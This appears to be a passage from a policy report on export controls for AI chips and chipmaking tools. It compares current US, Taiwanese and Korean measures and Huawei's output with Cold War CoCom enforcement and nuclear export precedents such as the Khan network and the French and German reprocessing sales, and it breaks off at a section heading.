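Foundries used to rely largely on what customers told them about a chip's performance. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a CSIS paper co-written by a former TSMC lawyer, explains that a foundry must now presume that any logic chip of the 16/14-nanometre generation or better is a controlled AI chip. The foundry can overcome that presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip's performance, or if the foundry itself or an approved packager confirms that the chip has fewer than about 30 to 40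 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The exact limit depends on the year and on whether the chip uses HBM.

Counting transistors is a good check because a shell company can't change the number by altering its paperwork. The rule also affects many harmless chips, since a phone processor made at 16 nanometres needs the same evidence. TSMC reportedly stopped shipping some orders that its customers had arranged to have packaged in China.

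CSIS doubts that BIS has enough staff to vet every designer and packager. But a few foundries are much easier to watch than the hundreds of resellers and data centres that handle finished chips.

Taiwan's government acted later, in June 2025, when it put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers. Taiwanese companies need a permit to export strategic high-tech goods to either one. American rules already covered TSMC's advanced chips, so the listing mainly adds a penalty under local law, though it may also cover some Taiwanese materials and equipment that American rules don't.

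### South Korea: memory exports and factory licences

BIS's December 2024 controls also covered HBM going to China, including HBM from South Korea. China again had time to prepare. In August, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's HBM, and that China provided about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year.

Washington has further leverage over Samsung and SK Hynix because both run large memory factories in China that need American equipment. In October 2023 BIS gave the companies open-ended permission to send that equipment to the factories. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the permission at the end of the year, and it then approved annual licences for 2026. There is no public evidence that BIS tied these licences to the companies' conduct on HBM, but needing permission every year gives them an obvious reason to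 be careful.

The AI boom has also reduced the revenue that memory makers lose by complying. CSIS expects data centres to account for 70 percent of demand for memory chips in 2026, and prices rose by about 90 percent in the first quarter. Samsung will easily find other buyers for the memory it can't sell to Huawei. The Dutch position is harder, because an older DUV machine that can't be sold to a Chinese factory may not have a buyer elsewhere.

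The shortage is also an argument against the MATCH Act. The Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC depend on ASML's machines and maintenance. If they lost both, they would produce less ordinary memory, and CSIS warns that prices would rise for American data centres and electronics companies. But weakening CXMT would help a government that wants to slow Chinese AI, because CXMT is China's best hope of making HBM in quantity.

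### How many AI chips China can make

McGuire gives four widely varying figures for Huawei's output in 2025. The first three are published estimates, and the last is a deliberately high assumption. The right-hand column below treats every chip as a 910C, which on paper is about 0.76 of an H100.

| Source | Finished AI chips in 2025 | H100e on paper |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all of China) | 200,000 | 150,000 |
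| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 200,000–300,000 | 150,000–230,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | 230,000–300,000 |
| McGuire's high case | 800,000 | 610,000 |

Huawei's chips are somewhat worse in practice than on paper. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. According to Blablová and Rahman, Chinese developers also complain that Huawei's software is unstable and poorly documented, so many use Ascend chips to run models and save their Nvidia chips for training.

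Even so, Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's. McGuire calculates that the 35,000 chips Washington planned to sell the UAE in 2025 had about half the processing power of everything Huawei made in China that year. In McGuire's middle case, Huawei produced less than 3 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and will produce 1 percent as much in 2027, even though its chip output rises from 400,000 to two million. McGuire supports keeping the controls and made these forecasts in December 2025. But even the high case, which doubles Huawei's output, reaches only about 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026.

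Memory seems to have been the tightest limit in 2025. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies that year, enough for 750,000 two-die 910Cs, but that an HBM shortage would limit it to 200,000 or 300,000 finished chips. If so, more lithography machines would not have helped Huawei much unless they went to a Chinese memory maker.

It is also unclear how many of the dies were made in China. McGuire suggests that TSMC may have made most or even all of the dies in the 910B and 910C. If so, Huawei has been using up a stock it can't replenish, and the 2025 figures overstate what China can make by itself. Huawei's plans are consistent with this, since the Ascend 950 chips scheduled for 2026 have less total processing performance than the 910C. But Huawei may also have chosen a simpler design because it was easier to mass-produce.

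### Whether pressure has sped up Chinese substitution

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that limiting sales would only push Chinese companies to build their own machines faster, Stanciuc reports. Some evidence supports this. In December 2025 China began requiring chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, according to CSIS. That month Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips, which the government aimed to have by 2028.

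But the Chinese government already wanted domestic chips. Its 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weakness, two years before the Dutch let ASML's EUV licence lapse, and it was subsidising chipmakers before that. The controls probably made more difference to Chinese companies. A factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to test an inferior local machine, so the local toolmaker never learns what to fix. Once foreign supply looks unreliable, the factory has a reason to help the toolmaker improve its machines.

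Blablová and Rahman found that the best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018 but only three times as fast in 2025. McGuire expects the gap to grow to 17 times by late 2027. The first comparison includes Chinese designs that depended on TSMC, so it reflects the skill of Chinese designers more than the capability of Chinese factories. McGuire's forecast is a better guide to what China can make without foreign factories, though McGuire assumes that both companies' published plans are accurate.

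CSIS takes the substitution argument further and recommends exporting more critical technology to China, arguing that each lost sale reduces American leverage. But China's dependence is useful to Washington only if Washington is willing to cut off supply at some point. Waiting also gives Chinese factories time to stock up, as they did in 2023 and 2024. The case for selling is stronger for machines that China will soon be able to make anyway. Selling EUV machines, or HBM while Huawei is short of it, would give China's AI developers more compute within a year or two, in exchange for leverage that Washington might never use.

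## Cold War precedents: allies, neutrals and diverted computers

During the Cold War, too, the United States needed other countries' help to keep technology from a rival. From 1950, it and its allies limited exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and by the late 1980s several neutral countries had agreed to police some re-exports. The allies mostly cooperated on goods they agreed were military. When Washington tried in 1982 to stop them from supplying a Siberian gas pipeline, they told their companies to deliver anyway, and Washington backed down within five months.

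### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work on 1 January 1950 and met in Paris. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, its first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. West Germany, Canada, Norway and Denmark joined within months, and Japan in 1953. According to the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, by the time Australia joined in April 1989, CoCom included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland.

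CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement at all. Its members kept its work secret, partly because some governments would have struggled to defend it at home. They agreed on three lists of controlled goods, which each government enforced under its own laws. The munitions and atomic energy lists caused little argument, but the industrial list was harder to agree on because it covered civilian goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines.

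A member that wanted to sell something on the strictest part of the industrial list had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could block the sale. In 1977 CoCom rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests, but the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. The United States also made the most requests, probably because its companies made the computers that communist countries most wanted. Washington has no such veto over ASML's sales today, so it has relied on claims about American parts.

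CoCom's industrial list grew to 285 items during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958 as tensions eased and European members pushed for more trade. China faced stricter controls than the Soviet Union until CoCom's members dropped the difference in 1957.

CoCom countries used two documents to stop diversion. Before a sale, the buyer's government issued an import certificate, usually promising that the goods would not go on to a forbidden country. After the goods arrived, it could issue a delivery verification confirming that the buyer had received them. The buyer's government was therefore answerable for the goods, along with the buyer. Today's end-user statements often rely on the buyer's word alone, as in the Aperia case in Singapore.

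But the documents did little to stop a buyer from reselling a machine a year later, and CoCom members asked only a handful of non-members for them. Few members checked on buyers in person or kept a list of known diverters. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987) calls the monitoring of exports to third countries "the weakest link in the multilateral system".

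### The Battle Act's unused threat

In October 1951 Congress tried to use American aid to enforce the controls. The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act, required the United States to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that knowingly allowed forbidden goods to reach the Soviet bloc. The president could continue the aid if ending it would "clearly be detrimental to the security of the United States", but had to report each exception to Congress. The Act allowed no exceptions for shipments of arms or atomic materials.

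No president ever cut off aid under the Act. OTA couldn't tell whether the threat had worked or Washington had wanted to avoid a confrontation. Allies sometimes shipped embargoed goods, and when CoCom had approved the sale, the president could cite that approval as a reason to continue aid. The State Department also published an annual report on the presidential exceptions, naming the countries, goods and values involved, and the publicity may have deterred some sales.

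The threat to cut off American aid was hard to carry out because a cutoff would have weakened the armies facing the Soviet Union. In 1953 more than two thirds of the $4.1 billion in aid that Western Europe received was military. The threat also weakened as the aid shrank. In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was more than three times as large as Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe, but by 1955 the trade was larger than the aid.

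CoCom survived the loss of this leverage because its members found the organization useful. West German officials told OTA that without CoCom the Japanese would be less careful about what they sold to Eastern Europe. Japan could cite CoCom's list when Moscow or Beijing asked for something Japan preferred not to sell. The Dutch and Japanese governments now have no such list to cite for their national controls on chipmaking machines.

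### The pipeline dispute of 1982

In the early 1980s, West European companies agreed to supply compressors for a 3,000-mile pipeline that would carry 40 billion cubic metres of Siberian gas a year to Western Europe. The Reagan administration objected that the pipeline would make NATO allies dependent on Soviet gas and earn Moscow billions of dollars to spend on Western technology. The Europeans wanted to rely less on OPEC oil, and their engineering firms needed the orders during a recession.

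Hardt and Gold (1982) followed the pipeline dispute almost week by week in *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, a Congressional Research Service brief. In December 1981, about two weeks after Poland's government declared martial law, President Reagan banned sales of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban stopped General Electric from supplying rotors for the pipeline's compressors. But a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the rotors under a General Electric licence, so on 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. The United States thus claimed authority over foreign goods made with American technology, much as it does today under the foreign direct product rule.

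European governments responded by ordering companies to deliver. Britain used a 1980 law written to protect its trade from foreign interference, and France used a 1959 law that let it requisition a company's services. Dresser France's American parent company, based in Dallas, told it to stop work, while the French government told it to deliver all 21 compressors it had promised.

In August a freighter left Le Havre with the first three compressors. Washington barred Dresser France and another French company from receiving any American goods, services or technology. Within weeks it decided to limit such penalties to oil and gas equipment, and it imposed the narrower penalties on British, Italian and West German companies as they shipped their own turbines and compressors. Washington had threatened companies in four countries at once, so to make the threat fully credible it would have had to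 damage trade with its main allies.

Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November. In a letter to Margaret Thatcher the day before, he called the allies' new agreement on trade with the East "a victory for the Western Alliance". The allies had mainly agreed to work on common policies for energy, credit and high technology, with results expected in a few months. In June, Reagan had said the aim of the sanctions was reconciliation in Poland (Reagan Library, 1982), but his letter to Thatcher still described Poland as suffering under martial law.

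The administration had estimated that the ban would delay the pipeline by up to two years. Edward Hewett of the Brookings Institution told the Senate in July that the ban was unlikely to cause significant delay, because the Soviet Union could combine its own turbines with the European ones already available. Hewett's view seems more plausible, because the extended ban lasted less than five months and European companies were shipping for much of that time. American companies lost business because of the ban. General Electric lost a licence for $175 million of parts, and Japan let Komatsu sell the Soviet Union pipelaying machines similar to the Caterpillar ones that Washington had embargoed.

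The dispute left European governments more hostile to American claims over their companies. In February 1986 the European Parliament urged member states to adopt blocking laws like Britain's, according to the National Academies. Yet in the same period CoCom's members agreed to tighten controls on machine tools, software and semiconductor manufacturing equipment. They accepted that these goods could help the Soviet military, whereas few Europeans believed that a gas pipeline could.

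### Toshiba and Kongsberg

Even when governments agreed on what to control, they might not enforce the controls. By early 1980 Soviet officials had learned from an American spy ring that the US Navy could track their submarines by propeller noise, so they looked for machines that could make quieter propellers. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes how they got the machines from two companies in CoCom countries.

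Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines under contracts signed in 1981. Kongsberg Trade, part of a state-owned Norwegian arms company, supplied the computers that guided them. The machines could cut along nine axes, but the export papers listed two, a number within CoCom's limits. The papers also named a civilian site in Leningrad as the destination, but some of the equipment went to a naval shipyard near the city.

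The sellers didn't need a third country to hide the route because licensing officials in their own countries accepted the false papers. Japan had 34 inspectors for CoCom goods and Norway had six licensing officials, compared with 488 in the US Commerce Department's licensing office. According to Japanese officials, the scheme was discovered when a trading company's Moscow manager asked for money to keep quiet, didn't get it, and wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. The public learned of it in April 1987.

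Both governments acted quickly once the sales were public:

- Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager and proposed a stricter export law.
- Japan arrested two Toshiba Machine employees and barred the company from trading with the Soviet bloc for a year.
- It also raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors to 80.

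The United States had less direct authority, because the machines were entirely foreign and its export law didn't cover them. It could still restrict access to the American market. In June 1987 the Senate voted to ban imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg, including the parent companies, for two to five years. The Reagan administration opposed this, as did large American companies such as IBM and AT&T, many of which bought parts or products from Toshiba. The trade law Congress passed in 1988 banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, but not from the parent company's much larger consumer business.

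This pressure probably did more to improve enforcement than the pipeline sanctions had. Washington was asking Japan and Norway to apply rules they already accepted, and the sales had embarrassed both governments. The pressure came too late to affect the machines, which had been in the Soviet Union for years.

Japan disputed the American view of the damage. One Pentagon official said the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that catching up would cost the United States $25 billion to $30 billion. By another estimate, modifying American detection equipment could cost more than $10 billion. The Soviet Union had made submarine advances of its own, so not all of its progress came from Toshiba's machines.

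### The VAX computers

The best-known computer diversion of the period went through countries outside CoCom. The American company Digital Equipment Corporation made a powerful line of minicomputers called VAX. In November 1983 West German authorities seized a shipment of VAX equipment that had come through South Africa and Scandinavia, according to Tech Monitor. A few days later The Press' *Computer probe* (1983) reported that Swedish police and customs officers were watching four more crates in the port of Helsingborg. In December Sweden barred the computers from going on to the Soviet Union, The New York Times reported.

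As in the recent chip cases, an apparently legitimate first sale was followed by shipments through several ports. American officials needed Sweden's cooperation because they could not have stopped the crates in Helsingborg themselves.

A government list of forbidden high-technology customers was little use if the seller didn't know who controlled the buyer. Time reported that Richard Mueller, a West German businessman, had been on such a list since 1981. A company he controlled still bought two other VAX computers from Digital's West German subsidiary between 1981 and 1983, and they went missing.

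The US Defense Department eventually got the computers seized in West Germany. It traded them to the Air Force for an old IBM machine, which it used to track export licences. A sign dedicated the computer centre to "the KGB, which funded this project".

### What the neutral countries agreed to

Sweden, Switzerland and Austria stayed out of CoCom to protect their neutrality. All three could resell imported technology, and Sweden and Switzerland also made some of the goods on CoCom's lists. In 1979 OTA described Swedish and Swiss cooperation as informal and somewhat unpredictable. Both countries wanted to avoid sales that would cause a serious confrontation with CoCom's members, but neither wanted a formal commitment.

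In the 1980s CoCom's members tried to get firmer commitments. They reviewed about 20 non-members and sorted them by aims and controls. They classed Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Ireland as neutrals that applied some controls, and put Singapore, Malaysia and India in a group that applied few or none.

Washington wanted non-members to block unauthorised re-exports of CoCom goods, monitor authorised ones, control similar products of their own, and help with enforcement. The European neutrals agreed to much less. By 1987 they had accepted controls on selected goods from CoCom countries and agreed to coordinate with the country each item came from. In most cases they did not control their own products, so a neutral government could say it was respecting the supplier's conditions without joining an embargo.

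In return they could expect easier access to Western technology. CoCom governments had begun to consider a country's safeguards when licensing exports to it. American law went further and promised countries with controls equivalent to CoCom's the same licensing terms as members. Exporters could then ship less sensitive goods to them under a general licence, without applying for each sale, and other applications would go through automatically after 15 or 30 days.

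The neutrals' agreements fell well short of American criteria, so they had a weak claim to the full package. But the law specified what they would gain by cooperating more fully, an assurance that Malaysia did not get in its 2025 trade agreement.

### The effect on Soviet computing

The Soviet Union was far behind in computers by the 1980s. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* forecast that it would not have a supercomputer before 1985, nine years after an American company delivered the first commercial one. High-performance disk drives were another serious weakness.

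It is hard to say how much of this gap the controls caused. By the early 1950s Britain, France, West Germany, Sweden and the Soviet Union had built working electronic computers. By the mid-1960s the American lead over all of them was overwhelming, even though the West Europeans could trade freely with the United States. The Soviet Union would therefore probably have fallen behind even without controls. Unlike the Soviet Union, however, the West Europeans could buy American machines and work with American companies.

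The loosening of controls in the 1970s is another imperfect test. CoCom approved $21 million of computer sales to communist countries in 1971 and $168 million in 1977, yet the Soviet Union remained far behind in computing. But the sales were small for such a large economy, and the approvals excluded the most sensitive machines.

From the mid-1960s, Soviet planners also chose to copy American computers, first IBM's 360 and 370 and later Digital's PDP-11 and VAX. Copying let them use foreign software and avoid some debugging, but they had to wait for each American design to appear. John McCarthy (1988), an American computer scientist and a founder of AI research, wrote in personal notes that the IBM copies had been moderately successful and the Digital ones less so. He pointed out that stolen documentation often didn't match the machine.

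Some analysts blamed the Soviet economy for wasting the technology it acquired. Wrubel cites a study in which Thane Gustafson argued that the Soviet Union failed to combine imported technology with its own industry and gained little from finished products. Pentagon officials gave more weight to the technology itself. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites*, US intelligence had identified more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 technical documents that the Soviet Union had acquired. Both views can be true, since a country can collect a great deal of technology and use it badly.

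The controls probably added some delay of their own. In notes from 1985, McCarthy suggested that stopping an advanced VAX might set back Soviet copying by six months, and thought this would matter because engineers had to start again from older models. The six-month figure was an informed guess.

McCarthy also thought that the Soviet Union smuggled only small numbers of computers, mainly to copy them. If so, CoCom's task was harder in one respect than enforcing today's chip controls, because a single smuggled machine could give Soviet engineers the design. A Chinese AI developer needs thousands of smuggled chips to train a frontier model, so intercepting even half of them would leave it with much less computing power.

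The computing gap also affected the Soviet military less than its size suggests. The CIA noted that Soviet weapons designers tended to avoid complex systems that depended on advanced computers. It expected this to become harder as Western weapons improved.

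## Nuclear precedents: Dubai, Malaysia and the reactor exporters

Dubai and Malaysia, which now worry American chip officials, were part of the nuclear black market 20 years ago. A Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts for Libya and shipped them through Dubai until October 2003, when officials seized a consignment in an Italian port. The UAE took almost four years after that to pass an export-control law, and Malaysia took six and a half. Washington also pressed several governments that exported nuclear technology. It got some sales cancelled and others weakened, but Pakistan and Brazil found other ways to enrich uranium.

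### The Khan network

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both technologies have civilian uses, so exporters could present their sales as ordinary energy business.

A. Q. Khan led Pakistan's centrifuge programme, bought parts for it abroad, and later sold the technology to other countries. Dubai became his network's main transshipment centre in the late 1970s, while he was still equipping Pakistan, according to Mishra (2006). Libya received its first 20 centrifuges from the network in 1997. It later ordered a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, which would have needed about a million parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*.

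The network divided the work among ordinary-looking companies. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman living in Malaysia, ran SMB Computers, a Dubai firm that the White House later described as a front for Khan (Wisconsin Project's *Nukes ‘R’ Us*). Another Dubai firm, Gulf Technical Industries, negotiated a $3.4 million contract for parts from Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE. The Taipei Times (2004) reported that SCOPE built a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia, to fill the order.

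SCOPE agreed to make thousands of aluminium parts of 14 types, according to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*. Malaysian police pointed out, in a report published by Iran Watch, that these parts could not form a complete centrifuge on their own, but the network was buying other parts elsewhere. SCOPE made only some of the centrifuge parts, and it also made parts for cars and the oil industry, which makes it more plausible that its workers didn't know what they were making. The government had a reason to play down the factory's importance, because the prime minister's son was SCOPE's majority shareholder.

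On 4 October 2003 officials in Taranto, Italy, took five containers of centrifuge parts off the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. Customs officers in Malaysia and Dubai had not stopped the cargo. The parts were in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo. This was the factory's fourth shipment, so the first three had presumably got through. A US State Department spokesman said the ship had gone to Taranto so that American investigators could seize the cargo.

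Libya announced in December that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme. It had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March, so the seizure was probably only part of the reason.

### The laws that followed

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every UN member to control goods that could contribute to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010* explains. The UAE and Malaysia now had a legal duty to act, but the resolution set no deadline for passing a law.

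Washington added its own threat in February 2007, when the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a list of "Destinations of Diversion Concern" in a notice called *Country Group C* (2007). The criteria included a large transit trade, weak export controls and a government that would not or could not help the United States intercept goods. According to FreightWaves, exporters to a listed country could expect to file more licence applications and face stricter reviews and more checks on end users.

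The UAE issued its export-control law six months later, on 31 August. According to the state news agency's *UAE President issues law on commodities subject to import and export control* (2007), the law lets the authorities ban or restrict imports, exports and re-exports for reasons that include national security and foreign policy. BIS never turned its proposal into a final rule, so the threat may have worked without being carried out. But the UAE also wanted American nuclear technology, and a credible export law would have helped it get the nuclear cooperation agreement it signed with the United States in 2009. In that agreement, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel.

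Iran complained about the new law, and one of its newspapers warned that trade restrictions would hurt the UAE's economy. Export Law Blog's *UAE Responds to U.S. Pressure and Adopts Export Laws* took the complaints as an implicit admission that sensitive goods were reaching Iran through the UAE. Iran may also have worried about its ordinary trade, which was much larger than its trade in sensitive goods.

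Enforcement in the UAE seems to have improved from a very low level. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* says the country has intercepted more suspicious cargo since 2007. A comparison cited in *Export Control Regulations in the United Arab Emirates* found that the UAE had the widest gap between its non-proliferation commitments and its compliance, though that finding may mostly describe the years before the law.

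The UAE is still a busy route for evading sanctions. Between February and July 2025, the US Treasury blacklisted dozens of people, companies and ships based there, according to Chambers' *Amid shifting geopolitical priorities, US sanctions continue to focus*. These listings are a poor measure of nuclear smuggling, because many sanctions cases concern money or other goods. But they do show that Dubai still attracts front companies despite an export law and 18 years of practice.

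Malaysia adopted its Strategic Trade Act in the spring of 2010. According to NTI, a non-proliferation group, the country had little to gain in security from export controls and had tended to put economic development first. ISIS's *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls* notes that the Act spared Malaysia embarrassment at an international summit on nuclear security. It also says that smugglers had used Malaysia for transshipment in many criminal cases since 2003.

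The Act came into force on 1 January 2011 and covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering, according to Skrine's *Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Malaysia has used it regularly. In *Malaysia's Regulatory Updates* (2024), Azrilah Abd Aziz, a senior official, presented permit figures for every year since 2011 and described the disruption of a proliferation network. But permit figures cover only exporters who apply, and there is little public evidence on smugglers who don't.

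Malaysia took more than six years to pass the law that the Security Council required, but in 2025 it announced its chip permits only four months after the American request. It could move faster because the law already existed, and it also had billions of dollars of data-centre investment at stake.

### French reprocessing plants for South Korea and Pakistan

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device, and the United States began examining international nuclear sales more closely. France was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to both South Korea and Pakistan. South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, secretly authorised work on nuclear weapons technology late that year.

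South Korea signed its contract with the French company SGN in April 1975 (Choi and Lee 2024, *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*). Washington put most of the pressure on the buyer. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* described a plan to ask Seoul to drop the plant and warn that it could lose a loan for its second American-built reactor. The credits for that reactor came to $249 million, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive. American officials also threatened to withdraw US troops (Cleary 2012, *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*). Canada, which was also selling South Korea a reactor, made cancelling the French plant a condition of the sale.

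President Giscard d'Estaing of France was willing to see the deal end but wanted South Korea to end it. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, gives two reasons. If South Korea withdrew, the French government would not have to compensate its own nuclear industry. Giscard would also avoid appearing to give in to Washington, which mattered because he relied on the support of the Gaullists, who saw nuclear exports as part of France's independence. His foreign minister told President Ford in 1976 that France wanted its policy to appear "independent even though it is coordinated with you".

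South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. But Park didn't suspend the weapons programme until December, according to a CIA report discussed in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Choi and Lee argue that South Korea had also used the French contract as a bargaining chip, holding out for compensation and firmer promises of American protection.

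In return for France's help in tightening nuclear export controls, the United States loosened other controls, including one on supercomputers. In 1975 the American company Control Data asked for permission to sell France a CYBER 76 supercomputer for its nuclear weapons programme. A 1964 policy forbade such sales. Kissinger advised Ford in May 1976 to make an exception, writing that it could make France more cooperative on nuclear exports such as reprocessing plants. The State Department also supported French requests in CoCom, including one to sell reactors to the Soviet Union.

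Pakistan was much harder to persuade. It had lost a war to India in 1971, and an American arms embargo in the 1960s had left its leaders with little faith in Washington. When Kissinger wrote to the French foreign minister about the plant in March 1976, the minister replied that he saw "no reasons not to sign" the agreements that week, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1976). In August the Ford administration offered Pakistan 100 A-7 warplanes to give up the plant, but the offer failed. The Carter administration cut off development aid over the contract in 1977.

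France changed its mind gradually, deciding in 1976 not to sell any more reprocessing plants and then offering Pakistan a modified process whose product would be harder to use in a bomb. Pakistan refused, and France cancelled the contract in 1978. The French government would not announce the cancellation because it feared controversy at home, according to the Wilson Center's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978). American officials also kept quiet, and one warned that the appearance of American pressure would "severely embarrass" Giscard, DefenceTalk reported.

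Pakistan secretly looked for the technology to finish the plant, according to the Wilson Center, but the building remained an "empty shell" for decades. US intelligence thought the cancellation had sharply reduced the chance of a Pakistani bomb. By then Khan was already working on centrifuges, which did not depend on the French plant. The United States cut off aid again in 1979 because of the centrifuge work, but resumed it soon after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, because it needed Pakistan's help.

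### West Germany's sale to Brazil

In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil two to eight reactors, worth $2 billion to $8 billion, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. No country had sold the whole fuel cycle before. The CIA believed Brazil chose West Germany mainly because the Germans were willing to include an enrichment plant. American diplomats warned that other exporters would start offering such technology as a "sweetener" for reactor sales, according to the State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*.

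Washington asked Bonn to reconsider the sale, and suggested conditions in case it went ahead. These included joint ownership of the sensitive plants and a continuing German presence in them (State Department's *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State to the Embassy*). But West Germany was too important an ally to threaten over Brazil. Ford and Kissinger never raised the sale in their meetings with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt that year, and Kissinger decided not to use American troops in Europe as leverage.

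This mild pressure still had some effect. West Germany took its best centrifuge technology out of the deal and accepted international inspections, according to the Wilson Center's *US Diplomatic Efforts Stalled Brazil's Nuclear Program in 1970s*. Brazil instead got the jet nozzle, an enrichment method that nobody had shown to work commercially.

Carter's tougher approach achieved less. In January 1977 Vice President Walter Mondale asked West Germany to suspend the agreement for review, but in April the West German government confirmed that it would go ahead. In June, however, it announced that it would not license any more exports of reprocessing plants.

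Sarkar attributes the difference between France and West Germany to how little Washington had to offer Bonn. The French state also controlled most of the country's nuclear industry, so a bargain with the president could bind the exporters. West Germany had many companies, banks and ministries with an interest in exports, and Schmidt sided with them.

American policy had also made the problem worse. In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing long-term contracts to enrich uranium for foreign reactors. Allies that used American fuel began to doubt that they could rely on it, which gave France and West Germany another reason to develop their own technology and sell it abroad.

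The jet nozzle proved impractical, and the German-designed reactors ran years late. Cleary attributes much of the trouble to rising costs and Brazil's unrealistic forecasts of its electricity needs, so American pressure was only part of the cause. The pressure also had a serious side effect, as Brazil began a secret enrichment programme outside international inspection in 1978, partly because the inspections attached to the German deal limited what its scientists could do.

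### Ukraine and the Bushehr turbines

Siemens, the German company building a reactor for Iran at Bushehr, left after the 1979 revolution. Iran looked for another contractor in the 1980s but found none because the United States pressed possible suppliers to refuse, according to *Russian-Iranian Nuclear Cooperation* (Parrish and Wehling, 1998). In January 1995 Russia agreed to finish the reactor within four and a half years. Turboatom, a Ukrainian company in Kharkiv, was to supply the turbine for $45 million.

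The United States wanted Ukraine to refuse to sell a turbine for Iran's Bushehr nuclear plant. In February 1998 a State Department spokesman said that an agreement on nuclear cooperation with Ukraine "would certainly be linked" to the sale (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US-Ukraine Discord over Iran*, 1998). Ukraine gave up the sale on 6 March, and its foreign minister said this would cost the country $45 million (Nuclear Engineering International, *Ukraine reluctantly pulls out of Bushehr*). The two governments also arranged to send experts to Kharkiv to look at ways to help (Acronym Institute). They signed the nuclear cooperation agreement in May (Zaborsky, *US-Ukrainian Nuclear Cooperation*, 1999).

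Ukraine therefore got something specific for its lost sale within two months. Washington's gain is less clear, because pressing a supplier achieves little if the main contractor can make the same part. One American official said nobody else made such turbines, and others expected a significant delay. But Russia said it would build the turbine itself near St Petersburg, and even Ukraine's president thought Russia would have no difficulty doing so, according to the Arms Control Association.

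### Delay or prevention

Cleary compares American efforts in Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan during the 1970s and concludes that pressure on suppliers can delay a buyer but can't replace persuasion, because a determined government will look for another source or build the technology itself. Sarkar, working from American, French and Indian archives, also finds only partial success and compares the effort to whack-a-mole.

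Cleary doesn't estimate the delays in years. The dates give a rough idea, but other causes contributed to every gap.

| Programme | Setback | Later milestone | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Plant cancelled, 1976 | Never built a bomb | Relied on the US for defence and trade |
| Pakistan | Plant cancelled, 1978 | First nuclear test, 1998 | Had a weapons programme by the 1980s and tested just after India did |
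| Brazil | Centrifuges dropped from the deal, 1975 | Announced its own enrichment, 1987 | Shortage of money, less need for nuclear power |
| Iran (Bushehr) | Turbine sale cancelled, 1998 | First electricity, 2011 | Payment disputes, rebuilding a half-finished German plant |

South Korea is the only clear case of prevention, and there Washington threatened South Korea's security as well as its supply. The 20-year figure for Pakistan greatly overstates the effect of losing the French plant. According to the National Security Archive, the American officials who followed Pakistan's purchases hoped only that export controls would delay the programme and raise its costs.

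These cases may also understate the effect of pressure. Historians have written most about sales that caused a quarrel, and a supplier's quiet refusal leaves less of a record. Iran's failure to find a contractor in the 1980s may have delayed Bushehr more than Ukraine's withdrawal did, although war damage would have slowed any contractor.

### How far the comparison with chips holds

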